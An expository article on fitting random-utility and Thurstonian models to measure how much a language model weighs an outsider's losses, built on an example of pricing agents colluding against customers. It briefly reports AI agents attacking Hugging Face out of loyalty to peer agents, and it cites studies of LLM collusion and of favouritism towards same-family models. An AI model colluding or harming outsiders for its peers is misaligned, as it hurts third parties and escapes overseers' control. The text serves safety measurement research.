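# Random-utility and Thurstonian models for estimating how much an AI model values outsiders

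## The quantity to be estimated

Random-utility models are statistical models of choice which assume that a chooser assigns a number, called a utility, to each option, that a random term shifts each utility, and that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Given enough observed choices, a researcher can estimate the utilities. Thurstonian models, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, are random-utility models with Gaussian random terms. Psychologists and economists built random-utility models for people, who often choose differently when they face the same question twice. Language models also vary their answers to a repeated question, and researchers have begun to fit random-utility models to their choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), for example, estimates how strongly twelve language models avoid financial risk.

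The same approach can estimate how much a language model values other parties, including outsiders. An outsider is someone whose payoff depends on a choice but who takes no part in making it, like the customers of two firms that agree to keep prices high. The outsider weight, w, is how many units of its own payoff a model would give up to spare an outsider a loss of one unit. At w = 0 the model ignores the outsider, and at w = 1 it counts the outsider's losses as much as its own. A negative w means that the model would give up some of its own payoff to make the outsider worse off. The partner weight, v, is the same quantity for the other party to the deal.

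### How a language model answers a question

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit score. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

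Here $u_i$ is the logit score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which divides every score. The model draws the next token at random with these probabilities. The odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their scores, divided by τ. If token A scores one point more than token B and τ = 1, A comes up about 2.7 times as often as B, or in 73% of the draws that give either A or B. That share approaches 50% as the temperature rises and 100% as it falls towards zero.

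To measure preferences with this machinery, researchers use forced choices, which are questions that the model must answer by naming one option from a menu (the set of options and payoffs in the question). Buchanan and Foster give an example with two investment portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, option B has 12% and 20%, and the model is told to reply with A or B only. The model's first token is then its choice, and the gap between the logit scores for A and B summarises how strongly it favours one over the other. A drawback of this format is that the model cannot reason before it answers, and Buchanan and Foster liken such answers to fast, associative judgement in people. Because softmax gives every token some probability, a reply occasionally names neither option, so they keep only the valid answers in their analysis of sampled choices.

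For models whose weights are public, a researcher can read the logit scores directly. Developers of proprietary models typically hide them, so the researcher has to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

### What a utility function is

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. *Lessons from economics* warns against confusing two things economists call "utility", a person's good and a representation of preferences. Here the word has only the second meaning. A language model's utility function describes a pattern in its choices and implies nothing about whether the model feels anything or can be better or worse off.

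The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, just as a shelf's height can be measured from the floor or from sea level, in feet or in metres. Buchanan and Foster account for this in their model by writing an option's logit score as κ times its utility plus a constant shared by all options in the prompt. The constant cancels in every comparison between those options. The scale κ is the number of units of logit score per unit of utility, and the concept of utility does not determine its value.

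The outsider weight w does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the utilities, because it is a ratio. Doubling all the utilities doubles both the value of a unit to the model and the value of a unit to the outsider, so w does not change.

The weight w is well defined only if it is measured in a payoff that the model acts as if it wants. A person in a laboratory can be paid cash, but the right payoff for a language model is less obvious. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that nobody knows quite what models want and that models cannot receive money. They instead used a fictional world in which a model earns credits to pay for its own upkeep and is shut down if its balance falls below zero. The three models they tested consistently chose more credits over fewer when nothing else differed. A weight measured in credits is therefore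 meaningful for these models, though its meaning depends on the role that the prompt gives them.

### The running example

Suppose a language model sets prices for one of two firms and can either collude with the other firm's agent or compete. Colluding rather than competing changes the payoffs as follows.

| Option | Agent | Partner | Outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collude | +4 | +4 | −12 |
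| Compete | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's utility is its own payoff, plus v times the partner's payoff, plus w times the outsider's payoff. Competing is worth 0 and colluding is worth

$$4 + 4v - 12w.$$

An agent that gives no weight to its partner's payoff (v = 0) values colluding at 4 − 12w, so it prefers to collude when its outsider weight w is below 1/3 and to compete when w is above that. For an agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own (v = 1), the threshold rises to w = 2/3, because it counts the partners' combined gain of 8. Colluding reduces the total payoff of all three parties by 4, so an agent that weighed everybody equally would choose not to collude.

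The example assumes that the agent's choice settles all three payoffs and that the partner goes along, but real collusion is more complicated. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, observe that cooperation in a strategic game can come from concern for the other player, an expectation of reciprocity or a mistaken belief about what the opponent will do, while apparent selfishness can be a failure to plan ahead. A menu of fixed payoffs removes most of these complications. It is a three-party version of the binary dictator game, in which one person picks between two fixed allocations for themselves and another. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) treats that game as the simplest choice that can express a social preference.

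Adding up weighted payoffs is an old idea. In psychology, the welfare tradeoff ratio is the weight a person places on someone else's welfare relative to their own. The dissertation *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios* describes how people also infer one another's ratios from behaviour. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) uses a similar weight for language models. It models an agent's objective as its own payoff, plus a weight times the payoffs of all other agents, minus a penalty when the agents' actions lie far apart. That formula has one weight for all other agents, while the running example has one for the partner and another for the outsider.

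A weighted sum is also a simplification. An agent might refuse to collude because it dislikes the 16-unit gap that colluding creates between itself and the outsider, and on this one menu that refusal would look the same as one caused by a high w. *Inferring Hidden Motives* argues more generally that studies with small, hand-picked sets of payoffs often cannot tell distinct motives apart.

### Why the outsider's payoff matters

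A game that contains only an agent and its partner cannot distinguish an agent with v = 1 and w = 1 from one with v = 1 and w = 0, since both share generously and earn the same high score for cooperation. On the menu above, however, colluding is worth −4 to the first agent, which cares about everyone, and +8 to the second, which cares only about its partner. It is worth +4 to an entirely selfish agent, with v = w = 0. The agent that cares only about its partner therefore has more reason to collude than the selfish one, and training that raised v while leaving w at zero would strengthen the incentive to collude.

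The impact statement of *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, warns that cooperation may be undesirable when the agents disregard the utilities of others, and gives collusion as its example. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes collusion as, in general, secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others, and adds that it may be hard to ascribe any intent to simpler AI systems. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem of intent by defining collusion by its results, comparing the realised utilities of colluders and victims with those under a baseline way of playing. That definition suits a regulator who wants to know whether harm occurred. It is less useful for predicting what an agent will do when the gain is smaller or the victim's loss is larger, which requires something like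 w.

Existing measurements come closer to v. Perrault and Wilder offered models menus of credits for themselves and for one other model, and looked for the exchange rate at which a model was equally likely to accept or refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as much as its own when the prompt described that model as its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals, and valued them less otherwise. In the baseline setting, Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every counterpart's credits as much as its own, which is a partner weight near 1 in the notation used here. But nobody outside the pair lost anything when a model was generous, so the result is consistent with any outsider weight.

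Perrault and Wilder also give a reason to read v and w as descriptions of behaviour before reading them as kindness. When they told GPT-5.6 Sol that future counterparts would see its record, it valued the other model's credits more, which suggests that part of its generosity is meant to build its reputation. The same change barely affected Fable's choices.

The identity of the other party matters too. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put five models into seven settings where they could comfort, help or protect another model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for models of their own family, whereas Grok 4.3 did less for other instances of Grok. Within one setting, a model's rate of considerate behaviour could differ by as much as 75 percentage points depending on the recipient. These are rates of behaviour, not weights, and the recipients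 were other AI models, but the differences make it doubtful that a language model has one w for all outsiders. Anyone reporting an estimate of w should therefore specify whose loss was among the options.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack looks like a case, outside the laboratory, of agents harming an outsider out of loyalty to their partners. According to Cassel and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers" and sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. Cassel and colleagues stress that it is unclear whether concern for those peers drove the agents, since they may have treated the whole swarm as one self.

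Experiments with people disagree about whether harm to an outsider reduces cooperation. *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2014) found that people cooperated less with one another when doing so harmed an outsider, and concluded that only an aversion to guilt could explain the pattern. In a prisoner's dilemma with a passive third party, *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) traced the reduction in cooperation particularly to guilt-averse women. But *Conspiracy against the Public* (Johnsen and Kvaløy, 2021) found that people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when doing so hurt a third party. The working paper, *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018), explains that the harm was a forgone contribution to a public good, and perhaps people feel less guilt about withholding a benefit than about inflicting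 a loss. The 2021 finding could mean that w is negative or that a common outsider raises v. It would therefore be rash to assume the sign or size of w for a language model by analogy with people.

### From answers to a weight

Suppose the agent in the running example answers "collude" once. If its choices contained no randomness and v were known to be 0, the answer would show only that w is at most 1/3, which is consistent with anything from mild concern to active malice. If its choices are partly random, the answer shows even less, because an agent that colludes only one time in ten would sometimes give it too.

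Asking the question 100 times is better. If the agent colludes in 70 of the answers and they are independent draws, its probability of colluding is about 0.7, give or take nine percentage points. More repetitions narrow that margin, as far as the budget allows. But this estimates a probability, and w is a number of units of payoff.

Getting from one to the other takes a model of the noise. With the logit model, the random-utility model whose random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, and with v = 0 and τ = 1, the log-odds of colluding are

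$$\ln\frac{P(\text{collude})}{P(\text{compete})} = \kappa\,(4 - 12w).$$

A probability of 0.7 makes the left side about 0.85. If κ = 1, then w is 0.26. If κ = 0.25, so that a unit of utility moves the logit less, w is 0.05. If κ = 0.1, w is −0.37, and the same 70 answers imply that the agent would give up some of its own payoff to hurt the outsider. Separating κ from w requires menus with other payoffs.

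All three values lie below 1/3, but inferring a preference for colluding from a majority of colluding choices still requires an assumption about the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that choosing one option more than half the time does not establish a preference for it unless the shape of the noise is restricted. In the running example, let v = 0 and w = 0.4, so that colluding is worth −0.8 and the agent's utility favours competing. Let the noise add 1.5 to the value of colluding with probability 0.7 and subtract 3.5 with probability 0.3. The noise averages zero, yet the agent colludes 70% of the time, because adding 1.5 makes the value of colluding positive. Symmetric noise, which the logit and Gaussian models both imply for a choice between two options, rules this out. For human subjects, the paper proposes using response times instead of restricting the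 noise, since people decide faster when the options differ more. A language model produces a one-token answer in a single pass through the network, however hard the choice, so its timing is unlikely to help.

Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a language model's next token by softmax is exactly equivalent to adding a Gumbel random term, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit score and taking the highest. The logit form is therefore exact for this part of the noise, and an analyst who can inspect the scores can read the gap between them directly, without sampling. The gap still equals κ(4 − 12w), with κ unknown. Answers also vary for reasons other than the draw of the final token. A model that reasons first may produce a different chain of thought each time, and rewording the question or reordering the options can change the scores. No theorem gives the distribution of that variation,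 so the analyst has to choose one.

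## How random-utility and Thurstonian models turn noisy choices into utilities

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Handwriting quality has no physical unit, but people can say which of two samples is better, and their answers vary from one occasion to the next. Thurstone used this variation to construct a scale in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that the strength of a sample's impression varies between occasions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (large for an ambiguous sample), and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment.

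Let the impressions of options x and y be independent and normally distributed. Their difference is then also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The judge picks x when the difference is positive. A normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s is positive with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

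If the means are 1 apart and both σs equal 1, the probability of choosing the option with the higher mean is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. Researchers can observe only the proportions of choices, so they invert the formula to estimate the gaps between means. With every σ set to 1, the gap between two means is √2 times the standard normal quantile of the observed proportion, so a proportion of 76% implies a gap of 1.

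Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing of items that makes the impressions normally distributed, so the normal curve was part of the definition rather than an empirical finding. He pointed out that this definition can fail. Suppose a judge prefers x to y 76% of the time and y to z 76% of the time. With equal σs, the gap between x and z must be 2σ, so the judge should prefer x to z 92% of the time. If the observed figure is 80%, no set of means will fit. Thurstone calls the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but the law still provides formal checks of internal consistency.

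According to Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, the law of comparative judgment applies ideally when one observer judges every possible pair several hundred times. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, so judging each pair 300 times takes 367,500 judgments. Few people would sit through that many, but it is feasible to collect them from a language model.

### Gumbel noise and the logit model

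The logit model replaces the normal curve with the Gumbel distribution, under which a random term ε is at most t with probability exp(−e^{−t}). The choice probabilities then have a simple formula for any number of options. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley.

Let option i have mean utility μ_i and total utility μ_i + ε_i, with independent Gumbel terms. Define T_i as e raised to the power −(μ_i + ε_i), so that the option with the highest total has the smallest T. Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives

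$$P(T_i > t) = \exp(-e^{\mu_i}\,t).$$

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate of e^{μ_i}. Choosing the highest total is therefore equivalent to waiting for the first of several alarms to ring, and the chance that a given alarm rings first is its share of the combined rate:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\mu_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j}}.$$

With two options, the log-odds of x over y are just μx − μy.

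For most purposes, the choice between Gaussian and Gumbel noise matters little. If two options' mean utilities are 1 apart and each random term has a standard deviation of 1, the better option wins with probability 0.76 under the Gaussian model and 0.78 under the Gumbel model. The models differ more, proportionally, in the tails. At a gap of 4, the worse option wins 0.2% of the time under the Gaussian model and 0.6% under the Gumbel model, so estimates that rely on very lopsided choices depend on the assumed noise distribution.

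Several people arrived at the logit formula without starting from Gumbel noise. In 1952 Bradley and Terry proposed a model of paired comparisons in which each item has a positive strength and wins with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. This model is the two-option logit with strength e^{μ}. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's judgments, assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model (Cai and Zheng, 2026, *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*). In 1959 Luce derived the logit formula for larger menus from the axiom that, roughly, the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added. He also tabulated the formula's predictions for pairs and found them almost identical to Thurstone's.

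Economists needed to predict choices among options that nobody had yet been offered, such as a new bus route. Estimating a separate strength for every item doesn't help, because a new option has no estimate. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972, published in 1974) models utility as a weighted sum of an option's measured attributes. The analyst estimates one coefficient per attribute and can apply the coefficients to any new option. This is the version that suits the outsider weight, because the attributes can be the payoffs of the three parties.

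Yellott asked whether Thurstone's theory yields Luce's axiom only when the noise is Gumbel. If an experiment contains only pairs, other noise distributions also yield it, because their independent random terms can have differences with the same logistic distribution. Adding choices among three options leaves only Gumbel noise. Yellott later found that such choices do not identify every noise distribution, since two models with different kinds of noise can still give the same choice probabilities. Forced choices between two options therefore give evidence about the distribution of the difference between the random terms, and much less about the terms themselves.

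### Fitting the model to repeated choices

In the running example, the logit model makes the log-odds of colluding

$$\frac{\kappa}{\tau}\,(4 + 4v - 12w).$$

When κ/τ = 0.5 and v = 0, an agent with w = 0.2 has log-odds of colluding of 0.8, which is a probability of 0.69. With w = 0.5, the log-odds fall to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

An analyst works in the other direction, from counts of answers to coefficients. Suppose that menu i appears n_i times and the agent colludes k_i times. Write a_i, b_i and c_i for the changes that colluding makes to the payoffs of the agent, the partner and the outsider. The model says that

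$$\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \beta_{own}a_i + \beta_{partner}b_i + \beta_{out}c_i.$$

The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed answers. If the answers are independent, its logarithm, apart from a constant, is

$$\ln L = \sum_i \big[k_i \ln P_i + (n_i-k_i)\ln(1-P_i)\big].$$

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the coefficients that maximize this sum. A computer can start with all three at zero, where every P_i is one half, and repeatedly adjust them to increase the sum. The slope with respect to β_out is the sum of c_i(k_i − n_iP_i), where each difference between the observed and predicted number of collusive answers is weighted by the outsider's payoff. At the maximum, this slope and the slopes for the other coefficients are all zero. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that the logit log-likelihood is strictly concave, so the search can't get stuck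 at a lower peak. Strict concavity requires menus whose payoffs vary independently enough to separate the coefficients.

Suppose v is known to be 0 and the agent colludes in 69 of 100 answers to the original menu. The log-odds are 0.80, so 4β_own − 12β_out = 0.80, which infinitely many pairs of coefficients satisfy. Suppose the agent also colludes in 83 of 100 answers to a second menu, on which the outsider loses only 4. This gives 4β_own − 4β_out = 1.59. Solving both equations yields β_own = 0.49 and β_out = 0.10, so w is 0.20. With a third menu there would usually be no exact solution, and maximum likelihood would choose the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable.

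The compromise gives more weight to some menus than to others. Thurstone warned that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable guides to distance, and he worked out weights for them by hand. In the logit model, 100 answers give an estimate of the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.2 when the true probability is 0.55, and about 1.0 when it is 0.99, because a single changed answer near the extremes changes the estimate a lot. The likelihood includes this weighting automatically.

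### Only utility divided by noise is identified

Multiplying every mean utility and every random term by ten leaves the option with the highest total unchanged on every occasion, so choice data cannot distinguish the original values from the multiplied ones. Thurstone dealt with this by taking one item's mean as the zero of the scale and its standard deviation, σ, as the unit. The logit model instead fixes the spread of the Gumbel terms, so its coefficients are utilities divided by the spread of the noise.

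In the running example, β_own equals κ/τ and β_out equals wκ/τ. Doubling the noise halves both coefficients and leaves their ratio, w, unchanged. But comparing β_out between two models is a mistake, because β_out depends on noise as well as on w. Suppose one model has β_own = 0.5 and β_out = 0.1, and another has β_own = 2 and β_out = 0.2. The second reacts twice as strongly to the outsider's payoff because its choices are less noisy, although its outsider weight is only half as large (w = 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the first).

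The cancellation works only if the noise is equally large on all the pooled menus. Assuming this can change the conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who studied choices between gambles. Alternatives to expected utility theory fitted those choices better than expected utility did when the noise was assumed to be constant, but no better when it was allowed to vary.

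A Thurstonian model can give every item its own σ, which helps when a chooser is consistent about some items and erratic about others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of three specimens, A, B and C, whose σs increase by half at each step. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, even though the gap on the scale between one pair is one and a half times the gap between the other. A model with equal σs would estimate the two gaps as equal, and any exchange rate based on them would be wrong.

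Estimating a separate σ for each item requires more data. With n items and equal σs, there are n − 1 unknown means, because one item's mean is fixed at zero. Separate σs raise the number of unknowns to 2n − 2. Three items provide three choice proportions for four unknowns, so the problem has no unique solution. Four items provide six proportions for six unknowns, which is enough to solve the equations but leaves no data for checking the fit. Items must also appear in more than one pairing. If "collude" and "compete" appear only against each other, their separate σs cannot be recovered, because only the sum of the two variances affects the choice.

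### Correlated noise and similar options

The formulas above assume that the random terms are independent. Thurstone described two ways this could fail. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which makes the random terms positively correlated, while contrast between the specimens may make one look worse because the other looks good. If the random terms have correlation r, the variance of their difference is σx² + σy² − 2rσxσy.

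If the correlation r is the same for every pair and the σs are equal, r only changes the unit of the scale, and Yellott shows that it cannot be detected. If r differs between pairs, assuming independence distorts the estimated gaps. Suppose two pairs each have a true gap of 1 and σs of 1, but r is 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. The better option is chosen 84% of the time in the first pair and 72% in the second, so an analyst who assumes independence would report gaps of 1.41 and 0.82.

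Menus with three or more options raise a further problem, because the logit model implies Luce's axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. McFadden's survey gives the example of a bicycle and a pony, each chosen half the time. If a second bicycle of another colour is added, we would expect the pony to keep its half and the two bicycles to share the other. But the logit model keeps the odds between the pony and the first bicycle even, so it predicts a third for each option.

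The same thing can happen with collusion. In the running example, an agent with w = 0.2 colludes 69% of the time. If the menu listed "collude" twice in slightly different words, the logit model would predict collusion 82% of the time, even though both options are the same action.

Replacing the Gumbel terms with independent Gaussian ones does not solve this problem, since the model still treats the two bicycles as unrelated. The noise has to be correlated across similar options. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) developed a feasible way to estimate such a Gaussian model, and *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (McFadden) relaxed the logit by allowing for perceived similarities between homes. For estimating w, it is easier to use menus of two clearly different options.

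### How much depends on the shape of the noise

If the noise is symmetric, an analyst can treat the option chosen more than half the time as the preferred one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise also has the same distribution in every pair, the analyst can rank options that were never compared with each other. If z beats x less often than it beats y, then x is preferred to y. But choice frequencies do not give the relative sizes of the utility gaps unless the analyst also knows the shape of the distribution.

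Noise can be asymmetric for ordinary reasons. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The utility of an amount m is m raised to the power α, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. The person takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the lottery's average utility is higher by about 0.05, because its utility is far above 1 when α is high. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

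That verdict depends on defining the preferred option as the one with the higher mean utility. An analyst who only wants to predict what the person will usually do could use the median instead, and would correctly predict the sure payment. The outsider weight can be estimated similarly. With v = 0, the analyst can raise the outsider's loss until the agent colludes half the time. If this happens at a loss of 20, w is 4/20, or 0.2, for any noise distribution symmetric around zero. The distribution's shape matters when no menu is near that point and the analyst has to extrapolate. McFadden's survey also describes an estimator by Manski that picks the coefficients that correctly predict the most choices. It leaves the overall scale undetermined, which doesn't matter for a ratio such as w. It also doesn't require a particular noise distribution, but it is less precise than maximum likelihood with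 the right distribution.

A different problem arises when the parameter of interest changes the size of the utilities. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that standard random-utility models can fail to order people by risk aversion. The working-paper version, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), compares a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. In a common specification, the logit probability of choosing the gamble falls until risk aversion reaches 0.75, then rises. High risk aversion shrinks all the utilities towards zero, so the noise outweighs the difference between them. Two very different levels of risk aversion can then imply the same choice probability.

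They prove that a random-utility model with independent, identically distributed terms avoids this reversal exactly when the utility difference always moves in one direction as the parameter increases. The outsider weight meets this condition because 4 + 4v − 12w falls as w rises. The condition may not hold in a larger model in which the outsider's loss is uncertain and the analyst estimates risk aversion alongside w.

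Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is to put the noise in the parameter instead of the utilities. In data on 253 people, this raised the estimate of average risk aversion from 0.66 to 0.75. In the running example with v = 0, w itself would vary from one answer to the next, and the agent would collude whenever its current w was below 1/3. Doubling all the payoffs would not change that threshold, so the agent would still collude 69% of the time. The ordinary logit predicts a rise to 83%, because the utilities double while the noise stays the same. Asking the same question at different stakes therefore gives some evidence about where the noise comes from.

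### When a model always gives the same answer

Suppose the agent colludes in 100 answers out of 100. The logit and Gaussian models never give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so neither can fit this result perfectly, but both can get arbitrarily close. With v = 0, w = 0.2 and κ/τ = 0.5, the log-likelihood is −37.1. It rises to −4.0 when κ/τ is 2 and to −0.03 when κ/τ is 5. Increasing κ/τ always improves the fit, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. In practice, the software stops at a finite value and reports a huge coefficient with a huge standard error.

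Even answers that vary across menus may not be enough to estimate w and the agent's noise level. Suppose the agent's gain is 4 on every menu, and it always colludes when the outsider loses 8 or less and always competes when the outsider loses 16 or more. Any w between 1/4 and 1/2 then predicts every answer correctly, and the fit keeps improving as κ/τ grows. Statisticians call this perfect separation. The data limit w to this interval but don't show where in it w lies or how noisy the agent is.

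The best remedy is to ask about menus where the agent is closer to indifferent, here with losses between 8 and 16. If the agent colludes at 10 and competes at 12, the interval shrinks to between 1/3 and 2/5. It may give mixed answers at losses between 10 and 12, which would let us estimate the noise too. If it instead switches abruptly from always colluding to always competing, it may never give mixed answers, and the data would then support only an interval.

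Another option is a penalised likelihood, which subtracts a penalty for extreme estimates. A simple version adds half an answer to each count, so 100 and 0 become 100.5 and 0.5, and the estimated log-odds are 5.3 instead of infinity. But 10 collusive answers out of 10 would give 3.0, so the estimate depends heavily on how many times the researcher asked. A Bayesian prior, which is a probability distribution chosen for the coefficients before seeing the data, has a similar effect. If the data only place w between 1/4 and 1/2, the prior largely determines where the estimate falls within that range. It is better to put the prior on w and the scale than on β_own and β_out, because a prior that looks neutral for two coefficients can be far from neutral for their ratio.

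### Lapses

Sometimes an agent's answer has nothing to do with the payoffs, perhaps because it misread the menu. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of such choices. If lapses fall equally on both options, the probability of colluding becomes

$$P = \frac{\lambda}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

where η is the log-odds from the payoffs alone. With a lapse rate of 10%, P cannot fall below 5% or rise above 95%, however strong the preference.

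Ignoring lapses can badly distort w. Suppose an agent has w = 0.2, v = 0, κ/τ = 2 and a lapse rate of 10%. On a menu where the outsider loses nothing, it would collude almost every time without lapses, and does so 95.0% of the time with them. When the outsider loses 12, it would collude 96.1% of the time without lapses and does so 91.5% of the time with them. An ordinary logit fitted to the two percentages with lapses puts w at 0.06, less than a third of its true value. Lapses keep both percentages close to the 95% ceiling, and the small difference between them makes the agent look almost indifferent to the outsider. The distortion is much smaller on menus where the agent is nearly indifferent between colluding and not colluding, because lapses barely change the odds there.

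To estimate the lapse rate, a researcher can include menus on which one option is better for all three parties. If the payoffs are large, an agent with positive weights on everyone should hardly ever choose the worse option, so the lapse rate is roughly twice the rate at which it does. If the wrong answers mostly share a label or position, the lapses do not fall equally on both options, and the formula needs a separate term for order bias.

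## Defining and identifying the weight on outsiders

The outsider weight is the ratio of two coefficients from the logit model:

$$w = \frac{\beta_{out}}{\beta_{own}}$$

The partner weight v is β_partner divided by β_own. Both ratios need payoffs in a common unit and a β_own above zero. If the agent is indifferent between the options on a menu and the partner's payoff doesn't change, w also equals the agent's gain divided by the outsider's loss. On the original menu the partner gains too, so this division gives w only if v = 0.

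### What else can look like concern for outsiders

The share of kind choices is a poor measure of w because it also depends on the menu and the noise. For example, one agent might have w = 0.5 and very noisy choices (β_own = 0.1), and another w = 0.4 and consistent choices (β_own = 2), both with v = 0. If the agent gains 4 by colluding and the outsider loses 12, the first agent refuses 55% of the time and the second 83%, so the second looks kinder. If the outsider loses only 8, the first refuses 50% of the time and the second 17%, so the ranking reverses although neither agent's w has changed.

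Inequality aversion is harder to rule out. Suppose an agent gives no weight to anyone else's payoff as such, but loses 0.25 units of utility for every unit of difference between its own payoff and the outsider's. If both start at zero, colluding opens a gap of 16 and is worth 4 − 0.25 × 16 = 0, so the agent is indifferent, as it would be with w = 1/3. Other menus that keep the agent ahead won't help, because its utility then rearranges into a weighted sum of the two payoffs. *Inferring Hidden Motives* makes the general point that a symmetric comparison term in a linear utility function can't be told apart from the payoff weights. Changing who is ahead distinguishes the two explanations. If the outsider starts 20 units richer, colluding narrows the gap from 20 to 4, and the inequality-averse agent strongly prefers to collude, while an agent with w = 1/3 is still indifferent.

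People's choices depend on who is ahead. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, offered students the chance to give up 100 units so that another player would gain 400. 73% did so when it left both players with 600, but only 33% did when it left the giver with 500 and the other player with 700. The samples were small, 22 and 36 people, and came from different cities. The trade was the same in both games, so no single weight fits both rates. Charness and Rabin therefore write utility as a weighted sum of the two payoffs, with one weight on the other player when the chooser is ahead and another when the chooser is behind.

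In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018, published in 2019) used a logit model to fit a similar form to the choices of 174 Swiss students and found three types.

| Type | Share of students | Paid to raise the other's payoff by $1, when ahead | When behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
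| Averse to being behind | about 10% | no significant amount | would pay 78 cents to *lower* it by $1 |

These prices are in the same unit as w. But a two-person game has no deal to distinguish a partner from an outsider, so it is unclear whether the prices are better evidence about v or about w.

An agent that values total surplus has a positive w but no special concern for outsiders. If its utility is its own payoff plus s times the sum of everybody's payoffs, then v and w both equal s/(1 + s), and it would be indifferent to moving 8 units from the outsider to its partner. An agent with w above v would object to the transfer, so a menu that offers exactly this transfer is a simple test for special concern.

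Some people who care about the total also care about whoever is worst off. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) combined the two motives in a study of three-person allocations, using a form that *Inferring Hidden Motives* writes as a weighted sum of the chooser's own payoff, the average payoff and the lowest payoff. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order, and the three parties are an agent, a partner and an outsider. The implied w is 0.5 when the outsider is the poorest, 0.17 when the partner is and 0.13 when the agent is, although the agent's values are the same in each case. An estimate of w from menus on which the outsider is always the poorest would therefore be too high for an outsider who is well off.

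Finally, an agent may follow a rule against causing harm. Suppose it has w = 0 but loses 2 units of utility whenever its choice harms an outsider, whatever the size of the harm. It then needs a gain of 2 to collude. Dividing that gain by the outsider's loss gives an apparent w of 1 for a loss of 2, 0.17 for a loss of 12 and 0.02 for a loss of 100. To detect this, an analyst can vary the size of the loss and add a term to the log-odds that equals one on every menu where colluding does harm.

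The rule may also depend on wording. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, review experiments that led researchers from preferences over payoffs to moral preferences, which payoffs alone can't express. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) argues from such experiments that a utility function must account for the language that describes each action. An agent might refuse an option called "collude" but accept the same payoffs under the name "option B". Menus on which colluding harms nobody can test for this, because an agent that still refuses is reacting to the label rather than the harm.

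### Which menus identify w

In many real deals, the insiders' gain comes from the outsider, so the outsider loses more when the insiders gain more. A researcher might copy this into the experiment by making the outsider lose 1.5 times whatever the agent and partner jointly gain.

| Menu | Agent | Partner | Outsider | Colludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +4 | +4 | −12 | 69% |
| 2 | +6 | +2 | −12 | 86% |
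| 3 | +2 | +2 | −6 | 60% |

An agent with v = 0, w = 0.2 and β_own = 0.5 produces these percentages. So do others:

| β_own | β_partner | β_out | v | w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.43 | 0 |
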